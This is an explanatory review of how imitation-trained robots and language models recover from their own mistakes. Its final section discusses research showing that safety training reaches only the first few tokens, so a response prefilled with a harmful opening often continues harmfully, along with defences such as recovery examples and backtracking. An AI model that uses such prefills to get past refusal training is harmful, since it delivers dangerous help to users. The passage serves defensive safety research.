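The cube result is direct evidence of recovery, but the comparison changed two things at once. The other expert learned without guidance from the original model, so its normal way of picking up the cube may also have been harder for the model to copy.

In a separate experiment on ten simulated tasks, Xiao and colleagues varied only how long the original model acted before the switch. They chose the switching point at random, up to a maximum of 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the task's length. Higher maximums made the recordings more varied, and the resulting models improved as the maximum rose to 60 percent but got worse at 80 percent.

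The expert's part of these recordings matters. In a test on 90 simulated tasks, a model trained on its own successful runs, with no expert taking over, succeeded 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent when trained on human demonstrations and 87.1 percent when trained on PLD data. Human demonstrations still worked better than PLD data on longer tasks that required the model to combine skills.

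### Learning from a label that says only who was acting

In most imperfect demonstrations, no expert finishes the task. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE, a method that uses such data to find routes back to situations in the expert's demonstrations. RISE uses offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from a fixed set of recordings how much future reward each action leads to. Someone normally has to define a reward for the task, but RISE gives a reward of 1 to every step by the expert and 0 to every other step.

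The method learns two quantities. Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the estimated value of the situation itself. If an action leads to situation s′, training adjusts Q toward

- 1 + γV(s′) if the expert took the action
- γV(s′) if someone else did.

The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is fitted to the Q values of the recorded actions, but errors count for more when V is too low than when it is too high. V therefore ends up close to the value of the better actions recorded in each situation. In symbols, training minimizes the average of

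w(Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where w is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.9, a V that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

A clone trained on all the data, good and bad, then generates several actions for the current situation, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q-value.

This gives the right answer in both situations when applied to the 90 good drives and ten bad ones with γ = 0.9. Staying in the center earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Steering back from half a meter off earns nothing at first but leads to the center, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Steering left from the center is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The car therefore steers straight when it is in the center and steers back when it is off center. Nobody had to mark the left turns as mistakes or the returns as corrections. If the left turn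 had led to a ditch from which the car never returned in any recording, its value would be 0.

This works well because all the drives pass through the same two situations. Real recordings almost never share exactly the same situation, and the researchers found that standard offline reinforcement learning often failed to connect them. The estimates of Q were reasonably good near the recorded data, but the clone's range of actions was too narrow and often left out the best one. RISE therefore discourages the clone from behaving very differently in similar situations. It also copies actions between recorded situations whose camera images are alike.

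The table compares RISE with cloning the expert alone, plain mixing, a method that adds only selected segments of the imperfect data (ILID), and the offline reinforcement learning method that RISE is based on (IDQL). "Play" data are recordings of people moving objects around without trying to complete the task. The last three tasks used a real robot.

| Task | Imperfect data | Expert only | Plain mixing | ILID | IDQL | RISE |
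|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg | Play | 18.7% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 19.6% | 50.7% |
| Piece assembly | Play | 14.7% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
| Threading | Play | 17.3% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Mug cleanup | Poor attempts | 31.3% | 32.7% | 24.7% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
| Square peg | Poor attempts | 8.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |
| Lampshade | Play | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
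| Cloth folding | Play | 0.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| One-leg assembly | Poor attempts | 25.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Plain mixing ruined the policy on the simulated play tasks but quadrupled success on the square peg when the extra data were poor attempts at the task. A likely reason is that a poor attempt still aims for the right goal, whereas someone playing may do anything in a given situation. This doesn't explain every result, since mixing in play data helped with the lampshade and mixing in poor attempts ruined the policy on the one-leg task.

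RISE did best on every task. With play data, the tests began from a wider range of positions than the expert's demonstrations did, so the gains there reflect an ability to recover from unfamiliar positions. The advantage was small for threading, which requires precision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating similar situations alike can reduce precision, and that engineers need to know where a task can tolerate this. The method also can't enable recovery if the imperfect data never come close to the expert's.

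A policy's own test runs can serve as the imperfect data. The researchers added successful runs to the expert set and failed runs to the imperfect set, then retrained the policy. After two rounds, the success rate rose from 26.3 to 49.0 percent on piece assembly and from 20 to 60 percent on the lampshade.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) offers some theoretical support for these results. It shows that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks. Its methods need task rewards, which are more informative than a label for who was acting.

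In *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, Park and Yang (2022) use imperfect recordings only to train a model that predicts how the environment responds to each action. The learner then practices inside the model until it visits the same situations as the expert. With this method, the error due to having few expert demonstrations grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. The error due to the model's mispredictions still grows quadratically, but engineers can reduce those mispredictions with easily collected data of any quality. However, the imperfect data must cover everything the learner might try, because the learner can exploit mistakes in the model.

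### Asking the policy for its better behavior

Engineers can also give the policy a quality label for each example during training, along with the situation, so it can learn good and bad behavior without confusing them. When the policy is in use, they always set the label to "good".

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built its RECAP method (2025) on this idea. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) describes how the resulting model, π*0.6, learns from demonstrations, its own runs and expert interventions, with values estimated from successes and failures. RECAP uses these values to label whether an action was better than expected, and the policy learns to act according to the label.

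As with filtering, it matters that the labels apply to individual actions, not whole recordings. If engineers label the ten distracted drives "bad" from start to finish, the training data contains no "good" examples from half a meter off center. Requesting "good" behavior there then gives the clone a combination of situation and label that was absent from its training.

A quality label also doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it correctly. In the block-sorting test, Wei and colleagues told the policy which way each demonstration sorted the colors, but restricting the swapped data to low noise levels still worked better than ordinary mixing.

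Miyamoto and colleagues combined a form of conditioning with selecting which failures to keep. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts at lifting a cube in a simulator. Their policy learns a small set of numbers for each recording, and training makes the policy's attention (roughly, which parts of its input it relies on) differ between successes and failures. When run, the policy uses the numbers from the successful recording whose first image looks most like the current scene.

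Adding all 50 failures raised the success rate only from 71.0 to 71.6 percent with an ordinary policy, but from 74.2 to 77.8 percent with their policy. They then kept only ten failures at a time, chosen by how closely the policy's attention during each failure resembled its attention during successes.

| Failures added to the 50 successes | Ordinary policy | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 72.8% | 75.8% |
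| Ten most similar to successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Ten in the middle | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Ten least similar | 70.4% | 71.8% |

The least similar failures were the least useful, which makes sense if a near miss contains mostly good actions. But the results varied by 2 to 7 points between training runs, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results also come from one simulated task, and the tests did not measure recovery separately from ordinary success.

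### Which properties of the data matter

The harm done by the conflicting actions matters more than the number of recordings that look bad. The maze data were 99 percent jittery, but jitter rarely made the robot fail, so mixing worked. The swapped demonstrations contained good movements, but copying them put the block in the wrong bin. Before adding imperfect data, engineers should check what happens if the clone copies the worst actions recorded in situations that the expert also visits.

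The benefit of imperfect demonstrations depends on how much the good data already cover. Wei and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to put objects in a drawer. They supplemented good demonstrations with data from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of varied quality. With 50 good demonstrations alone, the policy completed 68.2 percent of the task. Weighted mixing added 2 to 3 points, and using the extra data only at suitable noise levels did up to 12 percent better than mixing. With 150 good demonstrations alone, the policy reached 80.1 percent, and the extra data helped less. Each figure comes from only 20 runs. Policies trained on an unweighted mixture were too dangerous to run on the robot.

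To teach recovery, the recordings have to lead back to a useful state. Drives that end in a ditch can help a method such as RISE learn to avoid the ditch, but they are useless to a plain clone.

More imperfect data also isn't always better, because much of it may cover situations the policy already handles. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for changes in lighting and background. Adding 20 to 30 examples chosen for their effect on the policy's actions worked much better than adding the same number chosen at random. For recovery, the corresponding choice would be recordings that include mistakes the clone is likely to make.

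## Do language models trained only on correct solutions lose the ability to recover?

Training a language model on example answers is also behavior cloning. The situation is everything written so far, including the question, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In training, the model predicts each token of a correct solution from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts each token from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

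*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses long multiplication as an example. A model working out 1,234 × 5,678 adds 9,872 and 86,380 and writes 106,252 instead of 96,252. If its training solutions contained no wrong sums, the model had no examples of what to write after one. It may carry the wrong sum into the next line and get the wrong product.

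A car can undo a drift by steering back to the center of the lane, but a language model can't erase what it has written. It can only add a correction, and an error such as a wrong sum stays in its input for the rest of the answer.

### Exposure bias

Language researchers have long called this problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text that it didn't write. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), a survey, describes it as an imitation learning problem that can be remedied by expert correction, as in DAgger.

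Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which leads to poor text. They also explain why perplexity, the usual test score for language models, does not reflect this problem. Perplexity is calculated from the average logarithmic loss on held-out text, so it measures how well the model continues other people's writing rather than its own.

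An earlier study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), had more reassuring results. The mismatch between training and use caused only a limited loss of quality, which did not grow as the preceding text got longer, so the models seemed able to recover by themselves. The two findings may be compatible, because it is easier to return to fluent text than to a correct solution. A model can follow a clumsy sentence with almost any sensible one, but it has to correct a wrong sum to get the solution right.

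### Does a fixed error rate doom long outputs?

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that models which write one token at a time are doomed to fail at long answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

(1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. With e = 1 percent, the probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens, as in the driving clone's 100-step example, and 0.004 percent for 1,000.

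Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun stated the independence assumption in his slides and, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

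The third assumption matters most. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a chance r of getting back on course at each token. In a long text, the probability that it is on course at any given token is r/(r + 0.01). That is 91 percent if r is 10 percent and 50 percent if r is 1 percent, and neither figure depends on the length of the text. Miranda proposes checking which model better fits real success rates at different lengths, but reports no data.

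Recovery removes the exponential decline only if every mistake is repairable. If one mistake in 100 is permanent, LeCun's formula still applies, with e equal to the rate of permanent mistakes. When the model makes mistakes on 1 percent of tokens, that rate is 0.01 percent, so the chance of success falls to one half after about 6,900 tokens instead of 69.

A language model can't take back a wrong token, but it may still reach the right answer. As a commenter points out in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. Some researchers still treat errors as permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), for example, describes an early error as something the model can't roll back.

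The error rate also varies between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which are easy to predict from grammar and context. It cites a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can be wrong, each with a probability of 1 percent, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct about 40 percent of the time.

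This doesn't remove the exponential decline either, unless key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. With 900 key tokens in a text of 10,000, the chance of success is 0.01 percent. If the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the length, the chance is about 6 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest slower growth of this kind, but they haven't fitted their model to data. A stable share of 9 percent would instead mean that the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length.

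The formula also underestimates the chance of an error-free text when errors come in clusters. If the average rate is 1 percent but errors arrive in bursts of ten, about 90 percent of 100-token texts contain no error, compared with 37 percent if errors are independent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula but conclude, more optimistically, that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent increases that number from 69 to 693.

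They also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps, and the rate per token would be even lower because each step takes several tokens. A model with a constant error rate can therefore still produce long, correct outputs if the rate is low enough.

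### What a history of wrong answers does

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

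Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history reduced it further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

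The driving clone fails because its training data contains no views of the road from half a meter off center, but a language model's training data may well contain text that resembles a page of wrong sums. Human writing includes many texts by people who keep making mistakes, and the most likely continuation of such a text is another mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which would also explain why larger models are not immune, since they are better at predicting likely continuations.

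Reasoning models did not show the effect. These models write out long working before they answer, and engineers usually train them with reinforcement learning. When Qwen3 models worked this way, they were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The training may have led them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely text. But the experiment removed their working from earlier turns, and their new working did not refer to their old answers. The models may therefore have ignored those answers.

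Limiting how much of the conversation a non-reasoning model could see also helped. Asking models to check their previous total was less effective, because the checks took up space and introduced new errors.

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs by agents, which are language models that act over many steps. They estimated that about 33 percent of failures on WebShop (an online shopping test), 48 percent on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation), and 20 percent on GAIA (a test for general assistants) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' own interpretation of each failure and don't show whether the early mistakes caused the later ones.

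### Reasoning models with a wrong draft in view

Reasoning models do worse when they are shown wrong solutions to a problem before solving it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. They chose problems that a group of open models solved only some of the time, and took the wrong solutions from those models. The table shows average accuracy for six of the 11 models across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

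| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two strongest models lost 2 to 3 points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy. The sets contained 10 to 21 problems each, so the small losses are uncertain.

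The drafts were mostly other models' mistakes, but GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved its accuracy.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In a number puzzle that let researchers compare the structure of solutions, the new answers still resembled the wrong draft more than answers written without a draft did. When the models recognized for themselves that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly, so a model can notice a mistake without being able to recover from it.

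The two studies probably got different results for reasoning models because they gave the models different material to read. In the adding task, the history contained only totals, which a model could ignore, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked the models to check complete solutions.

Later work in 2026 also finds partial recovery. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 percent. In the other 45 percent, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Some of those may not be recoveries, because the answer may not have depended on the step with the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite a planted error.

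A model's chance of recovering also depends on how far it has gone into a failed attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Some of this drop is expected because the last part of a failed attempt leads straight to a wrong answer.

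*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on problems where at least one failure appeared in the model's working. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. They had little or no advantage on some other tasks, and ordinary models recovered better on LogiQA2, a logic test. Reasoning models can also do better by making fewer mistakes, as they did on two tests that combine text and images.

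Cheng and colleagues tested only models from 2025. Most were clearly affected, although the loss was small for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results don't show whether models released in 2026 still have the problem.

### Training on a mistake followed by its correction

The most direct way to supply recovery examples is to write them into the training solutions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems. A problem might ask how many backpacks a school has, which depends on several other quantities. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on.

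The researchers inserted a mistake before a step with a chosen probability. Each mistake was the name of a quantity that the model could not compute yet, followed by a special marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems.

Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the mistakes out of the loss, so that the model read them but did not learn to produce them. Noise injection follows the same principle when engineers record the expert's chosen action instead of the disturbed one. The table shows average accuracy over all of Ye and colleagues' tests.

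| Chance of a mistake before each step | Model also learns to predict the mistakes | Mistakes left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

On one set of problems harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 78 to 94 percent. Leaving the mistakes out of the loss barely changed accuracy.

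Models can learn from many mistakes without making them when those mistakes are spread over many different wrong steps. Suppose there are two correct next steps and eight possible wrong ones, and half of the training examples continue with a mistake. Each correct step then has a probability of 25 percent, and each wrong one only about 6 percent, so a model that picks the most likely step will choose a correct one. With a 20 percent chance of mistakes in training, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

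The models trained only on correct solutions had some ability to detect their mistakes. Using a small amount of extra training, Ye and colleagues could tell from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to compute, with 99 percent accuracy overall. But when they used this signal to make the model go back and try again, accuracy on the harder problems rose only from 78 to 80 percent.

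It was also hard to teach a model to correct mistakes after training it only on correct solutions. Fine-tuning a small set of additional parameters, a common method that needs little compute, did not work. Retraining all the model's parameters worked, but required about as much data as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be included in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

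Inserting a later step of the same solution too early, as if it were a mistake, worked nearly as well as inserting realistic mistakes. This data is easy to produce, but final accuracy doesn't show whether the models learned to correct more mistakes or learned which steps were premature and so made fewer.

### Why planted mistakes may not teach a model to fix its own

Wu and colleagues tested the second possibility directly, with less encouraging results. They fine-tuned three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model on only correct solutions. They trained the other on a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The training loss included the admission and the correction but not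 the mistake itself.

The planted mistakes improved accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The researchers then stopped each solution right after its first mistake and had the trained model continue. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94 percent of planted mistakes but only 8 percent of those made by the version trained on correct solutions. On multiplication, it recognized 78 percent of that version's mistakes but corrected only 40 percent, whereas it corrected 99 percent of the planted ones. Often its output noted the mistake and then repeated the same wrong number.

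The program that planted errors could reproduce most of the models' own mistakes. For at least 95 percent of their multiplication mistakes, it produced exactly the same wrong line within 10,000 tries at that step. The planted mistakes differed in where they occurred. A planted error can fall on an addition the model would otherwise get right, whereas the model's own errors occur where it rates the wrong answer as most likely, so it is likely to give the same answer again. To cover these cases, the training data must pair each mistake with the problem on which the model makes it.

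Ye and colleagues may have had better results because they used planted errors throughout pretraining, and because their models could already detect a premature step. Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but Sudoku moves are easy to check, and the models rarely recognized their own mistakes in either task.

Cheng and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when a draft was wrong rather than repair it. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples of finding an error in a draft and then solving the problem without referring to the draft, along with another 40,000 examples of reusing correct drafts. When the model was shown one wrong draft, its average accuracy on the competition problems rose from about 17.5 to 27 percent, still far below the 51 percent it achieved without a draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

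### Software agents that learn from successful runs

Developers of software agents often have a strong model fix bugs, keep the runs that pass the tests, and train a weaker model on them. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared what a model trained this way and the strong model it copied had written and read at each turn. The difference dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

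Their remedy resembles PLD, the robot method in which an expert takes over partway through a run:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over, with the student's history in view, and finishes the job.
3. The researchers discard the run if the final code fails any test.
4. They train the student only on the expert's turns.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, fixed it and tested the result. Unlike DAgger, this method provides no expert labels for the student's own turns, but it lets researchers check whether the correction led to a working solution.

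The larger student model had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 successful runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many real bugs the model fixed after further training, out of 500 in the standard test SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
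| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Same as above, but also copying the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Same as above, but keeping repetitive runs and not copying the student's turns | 36.4% |

A model trained on data that included corrections fixed 20 more bugs than one trained only on about the same number of full expert runs. This gain is modest, and comparisons with other published models are less clear. The developers of a similar model trained only on expert runs reported a score of 40.2 percent, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4 percent for that model in their own setup.

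Copying the student's turns removed nearly all of the benefit for this model, even though every run had succeeded. Copying them made no difference for a smaller student with 7 billion parameters. Training the larger student on its own successful runs, without an expert, made it much worse.

Testing only the final result misses bad steps along the way. Some agents repeatedly read files or ran the same command, yet still fixed the bug. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. These made up only 3.6 percent of the runs for the larger student, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. Even the best student still got stuck in loops. Among its failed runs that ended without a proposed fix, 54 percent were in a loop, compared with 58 percent before the additional training.

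Filtering runs by their final result also discards useful steps. On a harder set of bugs, the filter removed the 88 percent of corrected runs that failed. In some of those runs, the model may have found the bug and then written a faulty fix. Training on the useful steps would require labels for individual actions, as with the imperfect robot demonstrations, and Lauffer and colleagues did not try this.

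### Grading the student's own text token by token

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Later papers trace the method to *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), whose subtitle describes it as learning from self-generated mistakes.

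Suppose the student has just written the wrong sum, 106,252. It gives a probability of 95 percent to carrying on and 5 percent to pointing out the mistake, while the teacher gives 40 and 60 percent. One common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) ≈ 0.70.

Training reduces this number by making the student more likely to point out the mistake. Copying the teacher's solutions would not have taught the student to do this, because those solutions might never contain the wrong sum.

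On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger for text. In both, the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. The labels are much easier to get than a human driver's steering angles, because the teacher can process a finished text in a single pass. At each position, it provides a set of probabilities instead of one action. DAgger keeps the data from all earlier rounds, whereas on-policy distillation usually has the current student write new text.

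The teacher may be a poor guide in the situations that matter most, because it is also a language model and a flawed solution can mislead it, as the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest. If the teacher also assigns a 95 percent probability to continuing the flawed solution, the student learns nothing from that position. A teacher with access to the correct solution can do better, but as in the earlier experiment with such a teacher, the student may be unable to copy a recovery that depends on information it lacks. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) investigate when the method fails.

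### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it needs no teacher. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If the model writes the same wrong sum in two solutions and corrects it in only one, that solution alone earns the reward, so the correction becomes more likely. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to use reinforcement learning to counter exposure bias.

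The feedback is much sparser than in distillation. A solution of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 grades from a teacher but only one from the checking program. The reward for a corrected attempt also applies to the mistake in it, because the final score covers the whole attempt. But the student can become better than any available teacher, and it can learn whichever way of recovering works for it.

A model must recover occasionally before reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit. If it corrects a certain mistake in 10 percent of attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 81 percent. If it does so in only 1 percent of attempts, that chance falls to 15 percent. The model also has to make the mistake in the first place, so it gets little practice at recovering on problems where it rarely fails.

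*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses this by starting the model partway through its own failed solutions, much as robot engineers start a clone in a failure position. To measure recovery, the researchers used 131 math problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each model and problem, they took one wrong solution, cut it off at nine points from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each point. They report that their training improved recovery from misleading early steps.

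Wu and colleagues think their negative result helps explain why reinforcement learning has worked better than training on planted mistakes, since reinforcement learning uses the model's own errors. They did not run reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so their experiment doesn't measure the difference between the two methods.

### What ordinary human text already teaches

Few language models learn only from correct solutions. Most first train on huge amounts of human text, which includes arguments, corrections and changes of mind. This exposure may explain the self-recovery found in the 2019 study.

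Ye and colleagues point out that people rarely publish a mistake followed immediately by its correction, because they delete the mistake before anyone sees it. Published writing is therefore a little like a filtered set of demonstrations. Corrections in forums or marked homework usually come from someone else after the text is finished, so they may be better at teaching a model to criticize a complete answer than to stop partway through its own and fix a mistake.

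Training on human text can also discourage recovery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining on coherent text encourages models to build on existing text, which helps when a draft is right but hurts when it is wrong. Adding more text of the same kind would not necessarily change this.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning on correct solutions removes an ability that models gained in pretraining. Wu and colleagues report that their models showed no error correction after such fine-tuning. But their test detected only a set phrase admitting the mistake, which only the models trained on planted mistakes had learned to write, so it would have missed corrections worded differently. They also don't report running this test before fine-tuning, so the models may not have had the ability then either.

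## Does removing harmful examples leave a language model unable to correct harmful behavior?

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. The usual training example is a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal. A model trained only on such examples may not stop once it has begun to comply, just as a driving model trained only on examples of a car centered in its lane may not steer back after it drifts.

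Developers can prevent harm in three ways. For example, a model may not know how to make a weapon, it may know but refuse to explain, or it may start explaining and then stop. Only the last is recovery, and tests with ordinary harmful requests reveal little about it, because when a model refuses immediately, testers can't see whether it could have stopped after starting.

### Safety training that covers only the opening

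In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96 percent of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then compared its predictions for each token of a harmful answer with those of the version without safety training. The predictions differed greatly on the first few tokens and much less after that.

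Without safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its response began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can appear to succeed by teaching the model only to begin with a refusal.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful opening to 0.1 percent but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation at 100 percent. The model then gives one harmful answer in 1,000 and looks safe in an ordinary test, but it never recovers once it has started a harmful answer. The real model was less extreme, giving a harmful final answer in 42 percent of cases when the first five tokens were already harmful.

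Qi and colleagues explain why neither of the usual training stages teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people, who don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own responses, but it has already learned to open with a refusal, so it rarely starts a harmful answer and is rarely penalized for continuing one.

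### Examples that begin badly and turn back

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. Each of their "safety recovery examples" contains a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The abrupt switch reads unnaturally, which is another reason such text is rare in ordinary data. As in noise injection, the training loss counts only the correction, here the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful part.

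The researchers used 256 such examples. They included 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful part half the time and left it out otherwise, so that the model also practiced refusing from the start. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows how often the final answer was harmful.

| Harmful tokens already in the response | Original model | With recovery examples |
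|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This is a direct test of stopping, and the improvement is large. The model became only slightly less useful. In a general test of usefulness, its answers beat a reference model's 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. But every harmful opening in the test was within the range of lengths used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the model could stop much later in a harmful answer. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety.

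Later methods teach recovery in different ways. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to abandon an unsafe partial response and start again, with the abandoned text still in its context. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) warns that safe continuations written by another model may be unlike anything the model being trained would write itself. Recovery examples may not be the only solution. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training a model in stages to prefer safe answers suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training did.

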